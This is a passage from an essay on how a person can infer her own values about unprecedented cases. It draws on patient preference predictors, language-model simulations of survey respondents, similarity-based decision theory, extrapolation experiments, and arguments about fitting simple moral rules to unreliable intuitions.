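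One objection is that a decision about a patient's care should reflect her own values rather than the habits of people who share her age or race. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed a version tailored to the individual. It would use a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, with further training on material such as the patient's own social media posts.

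*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* rejects this version too, as its title indicates. Such a dilemma could arise from what the patient has written. If she has written plainly that she would refuse a ventilator, her family can read that without a model. If she has written only about her garden and her grandchildren, the model has to infer her wishes from something else, perhaps from what other people who write like that tend to want. It would then be relying on group data again, through its training.

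But this leaves out the intermediate cases, where someone has written a lot that bears on the question but doesn't answer it. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, continue to defend the personalised approach. Experiments are needed to show how much such writing reveals, and one early result is discouraging. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* found that a person's life story was a poor guide to their end-of-life wishes.

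*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgement into a factual question (what the patient would have decided) and an ethical claim (that doctors should act on the answer). The objection to group data is mainly about the ethical claim. Many relatives seem to make a similar distinction. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made decisions for someone else supported the idea of a predictor, but a common view was that they should still make the decision themselves.

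The woman will make her own decision about the copy, so no statistic can override her. If 80% of women with her background and habits would refuse the offer, that is evidence that she would refuse it too, but she can't learn from that figure what is wrong with accepting.

### Language models that predict individuals

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed test of such predictions. An automated interviewer spoke to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a standard questionnaire on topics such as politics, religion and family, and did so again two weeks later.

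An early version of the study reported an accuracy of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this meant the model's predictions were 85% as accurate as the participants were at reproducing their own answers. The revised version uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gives the unadjusted figures.

| Basis for predicting a person's answers | Correct |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
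| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and her other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a smaller model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| Her own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The most common answer would score 75% on the adjusted scale (59.3/79.5), even though it ignores the individual. The 20.2-point gap between that answer and the participants' own consistency is more informative. Demographic details such as age, race and politics closed only 1.1 points of it. Participants' own words were far more useful, with the interview closing 10.1 points and the interview and survey answers together closing 13.5.

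Other people's answers also helped once the model had rich information about the individual. With the interviews and survey answers, the smaller model scored 69.0% before its extra training and 75.2% afterwards. It reached only 62.2% after the same kind of training when it had just demographic details. The best predictions used information about both the person and the group, as in partial pooling.

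The results were worse for behaviour. Participants also played economic games for real money, in which they could share, cooperate or keep more for themselves. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions based on the interview and survey answers missed by 0.29 on average, while guessing the average choice missed by 0.28. The participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express without showing how people act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

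*Identity from the Outside* points out that these tests compare recorded answers. They don't measure whether someone's close friends would recognise her in the predictions, or whether the predictions stay accurate as she changes. The tests also cover fairly familiar subjects. The interviews directly stated the answer to about one survey question in ten, and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten.

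If the woman gave such a model her diaries and asked about the copy, it would answer even if the diaries contained little relevant information, but the answer might be generic. When the model was given only a participant's demographic details, its answers matched those of a version given no information about the participant 75% of the time, and matched the participant's own answers 61% of the time. She could ask which passages in the diaries support the prediction and read them herself. If they have little to do with copies, the prediction is probably based more on other people than on her.

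### Adopting someone else's synthesis

Specialists who have thought for years about strange futures may have found considerations that the woman would not reach in an evening. Hanson considers joining a community of these specialists and conforming to the recent choices of its most prestigious members. He grants that this is a reasonable way to gain acceptance, but he thinks it is an "especially poor proxy" for what he really values about strange futures.

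Research on conformity gives some support to his worry. *Social Learning with Intrinsic Preferences* (2024) found that when a question has no objectively correct answer, how people learn from others depends heavily on incentives. People conformed more when the setting punished them and less when it rewarded them. A community that shuns dissenters may therefore look more united than it is. One that rewards originality, as academic philosophy often does, could look more divided than it is, because members may defend positions in print that they would hesitate to live by.

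Hanson may draw too sharp a line between a person's values and those of the people around her. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) proposes that social influences form most of a person's preferences. If so, the woman's upbringing supplied much of what she now values, and the people who shared it are good evidence about her values.

This reply supports consulting the people who formed her, but it gives her much less reason to consult a community she might join next year. The specialists' culture did not shape her present values. If she spent five years among the specialists and came to agree with them about copies, her agreement might show only that they had changed her.

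She can learn more from specialists by asking for their reasons than by copying their conclusions. A specialist may point out a consequence she had missed, such as what a rule about copies implies for ten thousand copies that each exist very briefly, and she can then notice how she reacts to it. She can also test a specialist's theory on questions where she already knows what she thinks. If the theory implies that she may break a promise whenever keeping it becomes boring, she has reason to doubt that the specialist shares her values.

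This check will eliminate some theories but may leave several that disagree about the copy. Two philosophers could share her views on promises, forgetting and death but still give opposite answers about a mind whose memories survive in someone else. She would then need to find the assumption they disagree on and decide whether she accepts it.

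## Interpolating from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones

If theorists who share the woman's views still disagree about the copy, she can judge it herself, starting from the cases she is sure of. She keeps her judgements of those cases fixed and uses a simplicity prior to judge the rest. Hanson calls this interpolation, however far the other cases are from the known ones. But filling a gap between known cases is much safer than extrapolating beyond them, and most unfamiliar cases require extrapolation.

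### Between the known cases and beyond them

Suppose the woman is judging how serious it is to break a promise, and x is the number of people who relied on it. On a scale with no upper end, she is sure that the seriousness is 2 if nobody relied on the promise and 6 if four people did. Two short rules, 2 + x and 2 + 2√x, fit both judgements. Each extra person adds the same amount under the first rule, but less than the one before under the second.

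| People who relied on it (x) | 2 + x | 2 + 2√x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (known) | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 (known) | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 12 | 8.3 |
| 100 | 102 | 22 |

The two rules never differ by more than 1 between the known cases, but at a hundred people they differ by 80. If she thinks the first rule is three times as probable as the second, she could take a weighted average and get 0.75 × 102 + 0.25 × 22 = 82, but that would be off by 20 if the first rule is right and by 60 if the second is.

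She can also limit her error inside the range without choosing a rule. If breaking a promise never becomes less serious as more people rely on it, every answer for one, two or three people must lie between 2 and 6. For a hundred people, the same assumption implies only that the answer is at least 6. Her past purchases had a similar weakness, since they narrowed down what she would choose only for budgets near her old ones.

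Judging another familiar case may not help much. Suppose she decides that breaking a promise to one person has a seriousness of 3, which rules out the square root. The rule 2 + x now fits three cases, but so does

2 + x + 0.001x(x − 1)(x − 4)

because the added part is zero when x is 0, 1 or 4. For two or three people it changes the answer by less than 0.01, which she would never notice. For a hundred people it adds about 950. A simplicity prior gives her a good reason to ignore this rule. It gives her much less reason to prefer 2 + x to 2 + 2√x, since both are short.

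A case can also be new because it combines familiar features in a way she hasn't seen before. Suppose she rates the losses below from 0 to 10.

| | Memories survive | Memories are lost |
|---|---|---|
| Mind continues | Ordinary life: 0 | Severe dementia: 6 |
| Mind ends | One-day copy: ? | Death: 10 |

Each of these rules fits her three known ratings exactly:

- The two losses add up. Losing the memories costs 6 and the end of the mind costs 4, so the copy's ending is a loss of 4.
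- The end of a mind always costs 10, whatever happens to the memories. This is the mind rule, and it makes the copy's ending a loss of 10.
- Losing the memories costs 6, and the end of the mind adds 4 only if the memories go with it. This is the memory rule, and it makes the copy's ending a loss of 0.

A prior that penalises exceptions would favour the rule of adding the losses, because the other two rules each need a condition. But none of her known cases tests whether the losses add.

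### Rules that agree until they don't

Someone could follow one of these rules all her life without finding out which. Scott Alexander's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (Slate Star Codex, 2018) makes this point about the word "happy". In its example, a child learns the word from obvious cases, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain. These cases don't settle whether happiness means being satisfied with one's life or feeling a lot of positive emotion, so two people could learn different meanings and still agree about almost everyone. They would notice the difference only when they compared a Finn who is satisfied but feels little positive emotion with a Costa Rican who feels a lot of it but isn't satisfied.

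Alexander took his title from Lewis's *Why the tails come apart* (2014), which points out that when two traits are correlated, the people with the most of one rarely have the most of the other. For example, the tennis players with the fastest recorded serves were not the best players of their time.

Alexander thinks moral systems behave in a similar way. They all support giving to charity and forbid stealing from the poor, because everyone tests them against the same ordinary cases, but they give different answers about what an all-powerful being should do with the universe. He then doubts the tennis metaphor, because a player with a record serve is still very good at tennis, while one moral system's ideal future may be abominable by the standards of another. He prefers a comparison with the trains of the San Francisco Bay Area. Several lines share a route from Balboa Park to West Oakland,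 so a passenger making that trip can take any of them. After West Oakland, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line goes to Warm Springs, on the opposite side of the map.

The promise rules diverge in the milder way, since both make it much worse to break a promise to a hundred people than to four. The rules about the copy diverge like the trains, since the copy's end is as bad as any death under one rule and no loss under another.

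Alexander describes his own morality as an attempt to follow all the lines at once, so once they separate, he is unhappy with every destination. The woman may be in the same position if she has always cared about minds together with their memories and never needed to ask which mattered. She would then rightly feel that something was wrong with each answer about the copy, but the feeling wouldn't help her choose.

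### Estimating by similarity

She could also do without a general rule and ask which of her past cases the new one resembles. In 1995 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler turned this idea into *case-based decision theory*. Bhui, in *Case-Based Decision Neuroscience*, explains that they meant it for situations where a person can't sensibly list everything that might happen and give each possibility a probability. She scores an action a by

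U(a) = Σ s(p, q) u(r)

The sum runs over the cases she remembers in which she took that action. In each case, q is the situation she was in, r is the result and u(r) is the result's worth to her. Her present situation is p, and s(p, q) measures how similar p and q are.

Bhui's example is a traveller choosing between Paris and Sydney, neither of which he has visited.

| Past trip | Worth | Similarity to Paris | Similarity to Sydney |
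|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal | 5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Vancouver | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Paris scores 0.8 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, and Sydney scores 0.5 + 3 + 5 = 8.5, so he goes to Paris. Gilboa and Schmeidler also proposed a version that divides each score by the sum of the similarities. Paris then gets 9/1.3, or about 6.9, and Sydney gets 8.5/1.1, or about 7.7. The order reverses because a city's plain sum is higher when it resembles more of his past, even if that past was only fairly pleasant.

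Pape and Kurtz (2013), in *Evaluating Case-based Decision Theory*, use a version with an *aspiration level*, a standard that the person hopes to reach. The traveller subtracts this level from the worth of every remembered result. With an aspiration level of 7, Paris scores −0.1 and Sydney 0.8. A city unlike any she had visited would score 0 and so beat Paris. The score of 0 is only a default, so the theory still produces a choice in a completely new case, but no evidence supports that choice.

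The averaged version is more natural for estimating a value because its results stay on the original scale. However, an average can't fall outside the range of the known cases, so similarity is a cautious way to fill gaps between them but a poor way to extrapolate. Suppose the similarity between two broken promises is e^(−d), where d is the difference in the number of people who relied on them. The averaged estimate is about 2.5 for one person and 5.9 for both ten and a hundred, which makes breaking a promise to a hundred people no worse than breaking one to ten.

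The formula e^(−d) comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who proposed in 1987 that people generalise less from one thing to another the more different the two seem, and that the decline is roughly exponential. Similarity is about 37% of its maximum at a distance of 1 and about 5% at a distance of 3.

Pape and Kurtz tested case-based decision theory and Shepard's law together. They wrote a program that followed the theory, then compared its mistakes with the mistakes people had made in earlier experiments. Participants had sorted eight objects into two groups and learned after each guess whether they were right. In one of the experiments, the objects differed in shape, colour and size, and there were six ways of grouping them. In the easiest, a single feature such as shape determined the group, and in the hardest all three features mattered.

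With Shepard's formula, the program roughly matched how fast people learned and which groupings they found harder. Two other formulas in which similarity fell with distance worked about as well, so the exponential form wasn't essential. When Pape and Kurtz made all different objects equally similar, all six groupings were equally hard for the program, unlike for people. When they instead based similarity on the total of the digits that coded each object, the program learned the grouping people find hardest more easily than the one people find easiest.

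With perfect memory the program learned far faster than people, so to match them in one of the experiments, Pape and Kurtz gave it only about a 70% chance of recalling each case. An existing psychological model also fitted the data better than the program did. And because the same eight objects appeared repeatedly, the results don't show how well similarity works for an object a person has never seen.

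In the experiment with shape, colour and size, the program did best when it learned from feedback which features to attend to. The woman gets no such feedback about copies, and the averaging formula doesn't determine which similarities she should use. She might rate a death as a loss of 10 and a forgotten evening as a loss of 1. If the copy's ending has a similarity of 0.6 to the death and 0.3 to the evening, the averaged estimate is (6 + 0.3)/0.9 = 7. If she swaps the similarities, it is (3 + 0.6)/0.9 = 4.

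### How people value and predict new things

People seem able to work out the value of something new from memories of its parts. Barron, Dolan and Behrens (2013) studied this in *Online evaluation of novel choices by simultaneous representation of multiple memories*, using new combinations of familiar foods, such as an avocado and raspberry smoothie. They used an auction to measure how much people valued each food. In this type of auction, a person names the most she would pay, and a randomly drawn price then determines whether she buys. She pays the random price rather than the one she named, so she gains nothing by lying.

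The researchers also scanned people's brains. A brain region usually responds less when the same memory becomes active twice in quick succession, so the researchers could detect which memories people were using. When people imagined a new food, they activated several memories together, in areas that include the hippocampus, which is important for memory. Barron and colleagues suggest that this is how people can imagine and act on an experience they have never had.

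This is some evidence that reactions to new things needn't be as random as Hanson fears. But the auction measured what people would pay for a food, not whether they were right about it. Someone who likes avocado and raspberry separately may still dislike them together.

*Structured Representations of Utility in Combinatorial Domains* (2017), by Gershman, Malmaud and Tenenbaum, is about options made up of many possible parts. How much a person has to learn depends heavily on how the parts combine. Ten ingredients that a cook can include or leave out give 1,024 possible dishes. If the values of the ingredients add up, ten numbers are enough to value every dish. If any two ingredients might clash or improve each other, the cook needs 45 more numbers, one for each pair. *Learning Structured Preferences*, by Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum, starts from the observation that children and adults can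 infer other people's preferences from little data, even when the preferences have a complex structure. It models how people do this and tests the model on adults.

The woman's estimate of 4 for the copy's ending assumes that the two losses add up without interacting. A cook can check whether ingredients interact by tasting the smoothie, but the woman can't tell whether the losses interact from her separate feelings about the mind's end and the survival of its memories.

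She might try to check her reaction by asking which memories it came from, but this can miss some influences. In *The role of episodic memory sampling in evaluation*, Mason, Brown and colleagues (2023) showed people sequences of numbers, then asked them to recall as many as they could and to say how much they would pay for another draw. The prices reflected more than the numbers people recalled. Even if the woman can remember only a funeral, other experiences may have influenced her answer.

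Psychologists have studied extrapolation more directly by teaching people a numerical relation and then testing them outside its range. DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, trained participants to match the length of one bar to the length of another. The relation between the lengths was linear, exponential or quadratic. Participants were then tested on new lengths, some between the training examples and some beyond them. They could extrapolate well beyond what they had learned, which an average of remembered cases can't do. But those who had learned the quadratic relation varied widely in how closely they followed it, although they had all seen the same kind of examples.

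*Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning*, a doctoral dissertation, found that people learned straight lines more easily than several types of curve. When they had to extrapolate, they tended to rely on what they had believed before the experiment, even if they had learned the training examples very well. The woman may therefore choose 2 + x because she is used to thinking in straight lines, not because a promise to a hundred people matters that much to her.

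The researchers chose the curve in these experiments, so there was a correct answer outside the training range. The experiments show that people who agree on the known cases can extrapolate differently, but they don't show how a person should extend her own values.

### Inferring one value from another

Values can also be connected because one thing leads to another. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, discusses how an AI system could learn what people want when they never get to show most of it. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin wouldn't want a scorpion in the bedroom. Scorpions threaten health, and nearly everyone values health. He expresses the idea as

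V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here V(o) is the total worth of an outcome o to a person, and r(o) is its worth in itself. Each impact is the change o causes in the expected worth of something else she cares about.

His example is Miriam, who is considering a flu vaccination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that catching flu would be worth −10 to her and that the vaccine would cut her chance of catching it from 20% to 5%. Her expected loss falls from 2 to 0.5, so the vaccination's impact is 1.5. If being vaccinated has no worth in itself, 1.5 is also its total worth. An observer can calculate this without having seen her in a situation involving vaccination.

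De Font-Reaulx concludes that human values are far more predictable than AI researchers usually assume, even for unprecedented events. He offers an argument rather than an experiment, but cites neuroscience research that explains motivation by calculations of expected value. That research supports the view that people derive some values from others. It doesn't show how many values people hold without deriving them from others, and the formula requires r(o) to give a total.

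The inference works best when something new affects things whose worth is already clear. An unprecedented catastrophe would destroy so much that people value that its worth in itself hardly matters. But if the woman wants to know how bad the copy's ending is in itself, she is asking about r(o). In the example from the first section, the paperwork was worth 10 and a one-in-ten chance of dread subtracted 6, leaving 4. She should therefore accept if the ending itself is a loss of less than 4 and refuse if it is a greater one. She can infer this threshold from the links among her other values, but not whether the loss is above or below it.

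The method also needs her beliefs, which may be false. De Font-Reaulx imagines a smoker who values smoking only because she thinks it does almost no harm. He asks whether an AI system should go by what she wants or by what she would want if she knew how harmful smoking is, and leaves the question open.

### How the description affects which rule is simpler

Nelson Goodman found a problem for anyone who relies on simplicity. He invented the word *grue*. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But if all emeralds are grue, those first examined after that date will be blue.

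A rule can be short in one vocabulary and long in another. "Grue" seems contrived because its definition mentions a date. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", which swaps the two colours, would have to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise, so "green" would seem contrived to them.

The same thing could happen with the copy. People in a society full of copies might say that a mind "perishes" if it ends and its memories exist nowhere else, and that it "closes" if it ends but its memories survive elsewhere. They could state the memory rule as "only perishing is a serious loss", but they would need both words to state the mind rule. In ordinary English, the mind rule is "the end of a mind is a serious loss", and stating the memory rule requires an exception.

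Similarity depends on description too. The woman could compare the copy's ending with a death and a forgotten day in either of two ways.

| | Minds that end | Days of memories lost |
|---|---|---|
| A forgotten day | 0 | 1 |
| Death at forty | 1 | About 14,600 |
| The copy's ending | 1 | 1 |

The copy's ending is identical to a death if she counts minds, but identical to a forgotten day if she counts days of memories. She could apply the same similarity method correctly to both descriptions and get a loss of 10 from the first and 1 from the second.

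Goodman's own solution was to prefer words that people have often used in successful predictions. That favours "green" over "grue", but it doesn't help with the copy, because "death" and "forgetting" are both old and common words.

The woman can still test each description on familiar cases. If only the number of days of memories lost mattered, a death at ninety would be more than four times as bad as a death at twenty. Most people think a death at twenty is worse, so if she agrees, she must care about something else too. Counting minds doesn't fit either, since it makes the two deaths equally bad. She may be thinking of the years the younger person would have had, but how much time the copy loses also depends on the description. It loses none if she compares ending it with the single day the company offered, and perhaps decades if she compares ending it with leaving it running.

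## Fitting a simple rule that overrides some of the data

Interpolation leaves the woman's judgements of familiar cases unchanged, so any mistakes in them carry over into her estimates of unfamiliar ones. Curve fitting lets one simple rule override some of those judgements.

### Hanson's argument

In his 2002 paper on medical ethics, Hanson starts from the widespread feeling that health is special. People who would normally leave a market to competition and customers' choices are reluctant to do so with medicine. His argument against trusting that feeling runs roughly like this:

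1. Intuitions about cases are evidence of what is right, but some of them are in error.
2. Anyone looking for the principles behind them has to trade simplicity against fit. Simple principles leave large errors to explain, and only complicated ones keep the errors small.
3. The larger the errors she expects, the simpler the principles she should prefer. Large errors make intuitions about similar cases jump around, and she can't easily tell those jumps from real differences in what is right.
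4. Intuitions about health care show two widely accepted signs of error. They depend heavily on accidents of history, and they hide a bias towards oneself or one's own group.
5. She should therefore give them little weight, find principles that fit her other intuitions, and apply those to health care.

Premise 4 relies on Hanson's theory of how care for the sick evolved, and someone could reject that theory but accept the first three premises. Those premises support simple principles for anyone whose intuitions are unreliable in general. The conclusion in step 5 is narrower, since it only requires a person to ignore the data in one region and extend a rule fitted to the rest across the gap. The rule may be complicated elsewhere, but it will probably look simple in the gap because it has no data to fit there. Hanson thinks this could lead someone to a principle as general as utilitarianism,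 but doesn't have to.

By the same argument, two people with the same intuitions can reach different principles. Someone who expects only small, rare errors in her intuitions and has no special liking for simplicity will stay close to them, while a person who expects large errors affecting many intuitions at once will mostly keep the principles he favoured from the start.

### How expected error changes the best rule

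Suppose the woman rates how serious it was to break each of eight promises, on a scale from 0 to 10. The promises cover every combination of three features: she made the promise to family, she put it in writing, and she broke it without warning. She considers two rules. The *flat rule* gives every broken promise a 5. The *detailed rule* starts at 3.5 and adds 1 for each feature.

| Family | Written | No warning | Her rating | Flat rule | Detailed rule |
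|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 6.5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Yes | No | No | 4.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| No | Yes | No | 4.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| No | No | Yes | 5.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| No | No | No | 3 | 5 | 3.5 |

A *parameter* is a number she can adjust to make a rule fit. The flat rule has one, and the detailed rule has four, a starting level and an addition for each feature. (The three additions came out equal, but she couldn't have known that beforehand, so each counts.) Squaring each rule's misses and adding them up gives a misfit of 8 for the flat rule and 2 for the detailed one. She can then compare the rules with this score, where lower is better:

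score = misfit / (2σ²) + number of parameters

Here σ² is the variance of the error she expects in a single rating.

| Expected error variance (σ²) | Flat rule | Detailed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 + 1 = 9 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| 1 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0.5 + 4 = 4.5 |

Her ratings are the same in every row. She should prefer the detailed rule if she thinks her ratings are typically off by less than one point, and the flat rule if she thinks they are typically off by more.

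The score adds 1 for each parameter to correct for fitting errors in the ratings. When she adjusts a parameter to suit her ratings, she also fits some of their errors. On average, fitting those errors lowers the misfit on the ratings she has by σ² and raises it by σ² on a fresh set of ratings of the same promises, so each parameter makes a rule look better than it is by 2σ². Adding 2σ² per parameter to the misfit and dividing the total by 2σ² gives the score. The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used a theorem of this kind, by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, in a 1994 paper on why simpler theories often predict better.

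The score also penalises overfitting. A rule with eight parameters could match all eight ratings exactly, but it would score 8 whatever the value of σ². It would beat the detailed rule only if σ² were below 0.25, that is, if her ratings were typically off by less than half a point.

She can't estimate σ² from the rules' misfit alone. A standard estimate divides the misfit by the number of ratings minus the number of parameters. If the detailed rule is right, this gives 2/(8 − 4) = 0.5, a value at which the detailed rule wins. If the flat rule is right, it gives 8/(8 − 1), or about 1.1, and then the flat rule wins. Each rule implies an amount of error that favours it, so she needs other evidence about how reliable her judgements are. Rating the same promises again on other days would help her measure the noise, though not any bias.

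### When intuitions are very unreliable

Hanson, in *Minimal Morality*, asks what a person should believe if she expects very large errors in her moral intuitions. He thinks most people should expect such errors, because these intuitions change with the wording of a case and differ between individuals and cultures. He adds that moral philosophers don't much trust the intuitions of anyone outside their profession.

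In that situation, Hanson would rely on the simplest and most consistent pattern available, which he finds in everyday cases that most philosophers consider too dull to discuss. For example, it is fine to pick up a pencil you dropped or scratch an itch if nobody else minds. Millions of such cases fit the rule that it is usually good for people to get what they want. This brings him close to *preference utilitarianism*, the view that outcomes are better the more they satisfy everyone's preferences overall.

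He argues that common rules such as "don't lie" add less to this than they seem to. People make exceptions when following a rule would stop many others from getting what they want. When asked why the rules are good, people usually say that the rules help everyone get other things they want. Someone would therefore need to trust her intuitions quite a lot to have reason to depart far from the minimal rule.

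One commenter objected that the pencil example supports "I should get what I want" just as well as a rule about everybody. Hanson answered that Joe usually also thinks it better for Ann to get what she wants, if no one else cares. This is a fair reply if the aim is a shared morality. But the minimal rule doesn't help the woman much with her own values, because she is trying to find out what she wants. The rule is also simplest when nobody else objects, and by evening the copy may object strongly.

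### Priors and counterexamples

Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, credits Hanson with the comparison to curve fitting but draws a slightly different lesson. He thinks people who expect more error should rely more on their priors, whatever those priors favour. Most evidence is somewhere between perfectly reliable and uninformative. A scientist whose measurements were dictated by God could reject any hypothesis that didn't match them, while one whose instrument printed "6" whatever it measured would have only the prior to rely on.

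A prior includes background knowledge, hunches and general standards such as a preference for simplicity. Beckstead notes that some moral philosophers, including Thomas Nagel and Larry Temkin, are deeply sceptical about simplicity as a standard in ethics. Someone who shares their doubts could accept everything he says about error without moving towards simpler rules.

His approach also changes how much weight a counterexample should get. Suppose a person is 90% confident in a theory and then finds a case where its answer seems wrong. If her intuitions about such cases are right 60% of the time, whether or not the theory is true, the case multiplies the odds in the theory's favour by 0.4/0.6. The odds fall from 9:1 to 6:1, so she should still be about 86% confident. Five such cases with independent errors would reduce her confidence to 54%. But if the five are variations on one story, and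 a single bias could explain her reaction to all of them, together they may lower her confidence little more than one case would.

Beckstead allows that a single counterexample can sometimes be enough to reject a theory. His example is average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by people's average well-being. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a hell in which everyone suffers greatly, and a second hell with the same people plus many others who suffer slightly less. The second hell has the higher average, so the theory ranks it as better. People who found the theory attractive had mostly been thinking about happy lives, and they are very confident that adding miserable lives is bad.

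### Three reasons to expect large errors

Beckstead's first reason is the record of past moral mistakes. Many people confidently accepted slavery and the oppression of women, and even philosophers such as Aristotle defended slavery. Beckstead infers that people today make similar errors. He considers the objection that if morality is about people's own idealised preferences, people in the past may not have been wrong by their own standards. He grants that there would then be less error than there seems to be, but he thinks that failing to recognise plain mistakes as mistakes would count against such a view.

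That reply is about moral truth, but the woman wants to know her own standards. Aristotle's defence of slavery doesn't show that she misjudges what she values. Her own past is better evidence, because she can list judgements she once made confidently and later rejected. But some of those reversals may have been changes in her values rather than corrections of mistakes.

The second reason comes from research on bias. When people consider only one of two programmes, they will pay about as much to spare 9,000 people a kidney stone as to spare 90,000. In another study, participants preferred saving 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 to saving 4,500 in a camp of 250,000, apparently because the first programme would save a larger share of the camp. Moral biases are harder to detect than factual errors because there is often no agreed answer to check against. Beckstead therefore expects that researchers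 have yet to find many of them.

This evidence applies more easily to one person's values. Most people who saw the two kidney-stone figures together would presumably agree they had made a mistake. The refugee-camp case is less clear, because someone might reflect on her preference for the smaller camp and still hold it.

Beckstead also describes a study of overconfidence that is relevant to choosing σ². Participants gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answers to factual questions, but about 46% of the answers fell outside them. If the errors followed a bell curve, their variance was about ten times what the participants assumed. If the woman is equally overconfident about her promises, her guess of 0.5 should be closer to 5, and the flat rule would be clearly better. Judging one's own values may differ from guessing facts, so this only weakly suggests that her guess is too low.

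### Four judgements that can't all be true

Beckstead's third reason is a set of *impossibility theorems*, which prove that certain appealing judgements contradict one another. Many come from population ethics, which studies how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. One of the simplest is Parfit's *Mere Addition Paradox* (1984). The figures below are invented.

| Outcome | First 10 billion people | Another 10 billion people |
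|---|---|---|
| A | Well-being of 100 each | Don't exist |
| A+ | Well-being of 100 each | Well-being of 60 each |
| B | Well-being of 85 each | Well-being of 85 each |

A well-being of 60 is still a very good life, and the two groups in A+ have no contact with each other. Many people find each of these claims convincing:

1. A+ is not worse than A, because it only adds people with very good lives and harms nobody.
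2. B is better than A+, because it has more well-being in total and no inequality.
3. A is better than B, because once there are enough happy people, the quality of their lives matters more than their number.
4. "Better than" is transitive, so anything that beats B also beats whatever B beats.

A is better than B (claim 3), and B is better than A+ (claim 2). Claim 4 then implies that A is better than A+, which contradicts claim 1.

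The proof limits how confident anyone can be in all of the claims, though it doesn't identify which one to give up. If four claims can't all be true, their probabilities can add up to no more than 3, so nobody can coherently be more than 75% sure of every one. Beckstead reports that the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has identified five further results of this kind. Since a few philosophers discovered most of the known results, Beckstead expects there are many more to find. He concludes that population ethics should mostly be "an exercise in damage control".

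This reason doesn't depend on moral truth. If the woman accepts all four claims, at least one of her beliefs about her values must be wrong, whatever her values are. However, all three outcomes are far outside her experience, so the paradox gives her good reason to distrust her intuitions about vast populations but much less reason to distrust her ratings of broken promises.

### Overfitting in moral philosophy

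When an intuition conflicts with a principle, philosophers often add to the principle to accommodate the intuition. Powers argues that this risks overfitting, and cites the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who warns that a model with too many adjustable parts can fit almost any data without explaining it.

Powers gives the example of Kant, who held that people must always treat humanity as an end and never merely as a means. This principle makes no distinction between men and women, but Kant also accepted that husbands were superior to their wives. Powers treats the combination as a general principle with an extra parameter that fits it to what people around Kant thought about marriage. Powers doesn't claim that Kant reasoned this way.

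The extra parameter is ad hoc, since nothing else in the theory supports it. Someone willing to add such parameters could match any set of opinions, so the match isn't evidence that the model is right. The parameter also affects the model's answers about new cases, which could then imply that unequal incomes and unequal treatment in public life are acceptable. Without it, the conflict between the principle and common opinion would have been a reason to question the opinion.

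Powers sees the same risk in current work. When a principle implies an unwelcome answer about a trolley case, philosophers usually revise the principle and then test it on stranger cases. The index of a 2022 book by the philosopher Frances Kamm lists 25 cases under "trolley problem", many with further variations.

Powers thinks some remedies from science transfer badly to ethics. Choosing the simpler of two models is reasonable only when they are equally good in every other way, and philosophers rarely agree that they are. Agreement among models doesn't help much either, because they mostly give the same answers in easy cases and different answers in the cases in question.

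Powers recommends that philosophers revise a model mainly in response to cases that a simple recipe can generate and that call for the same kind of evaluation. For example, the recipe "harming one person would save many" generates both the switch and footbridge cases. It doesn't so easily generate Kamm's Tractor Case, in which a deadly tractor is also heading towards the five, and the person on the side track would stop it by being hit. A philosopher might reasonably leave that case out and accept a model that gives a strange answer about it. Powers admits that this is only a recommendation, and that some strange cases may matter for other reasons.

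The one-day copy is itself a strange case, so under Powers's advice the woman shouldn't redesign her rules around her reaction to it. But if she never tests her rules on strange cases, she has little reason to trust what they imply about the copy.

Powers assumes *moral realism*, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. On that assumption, Kant's exception for marriage was wrong however firmly he believed in it. But it might have accurately described what Kant himself valued.

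An awkward exception is therefore weaker evidence of overfitting when someone is estimating her own values. She can state the exception and ask whether she approves of it. She can also check whether it predicts her judgements of new cases, which an exception that only reproduced errors in her past judgements would fail to do.

### Errors that simplicity doesn't remove

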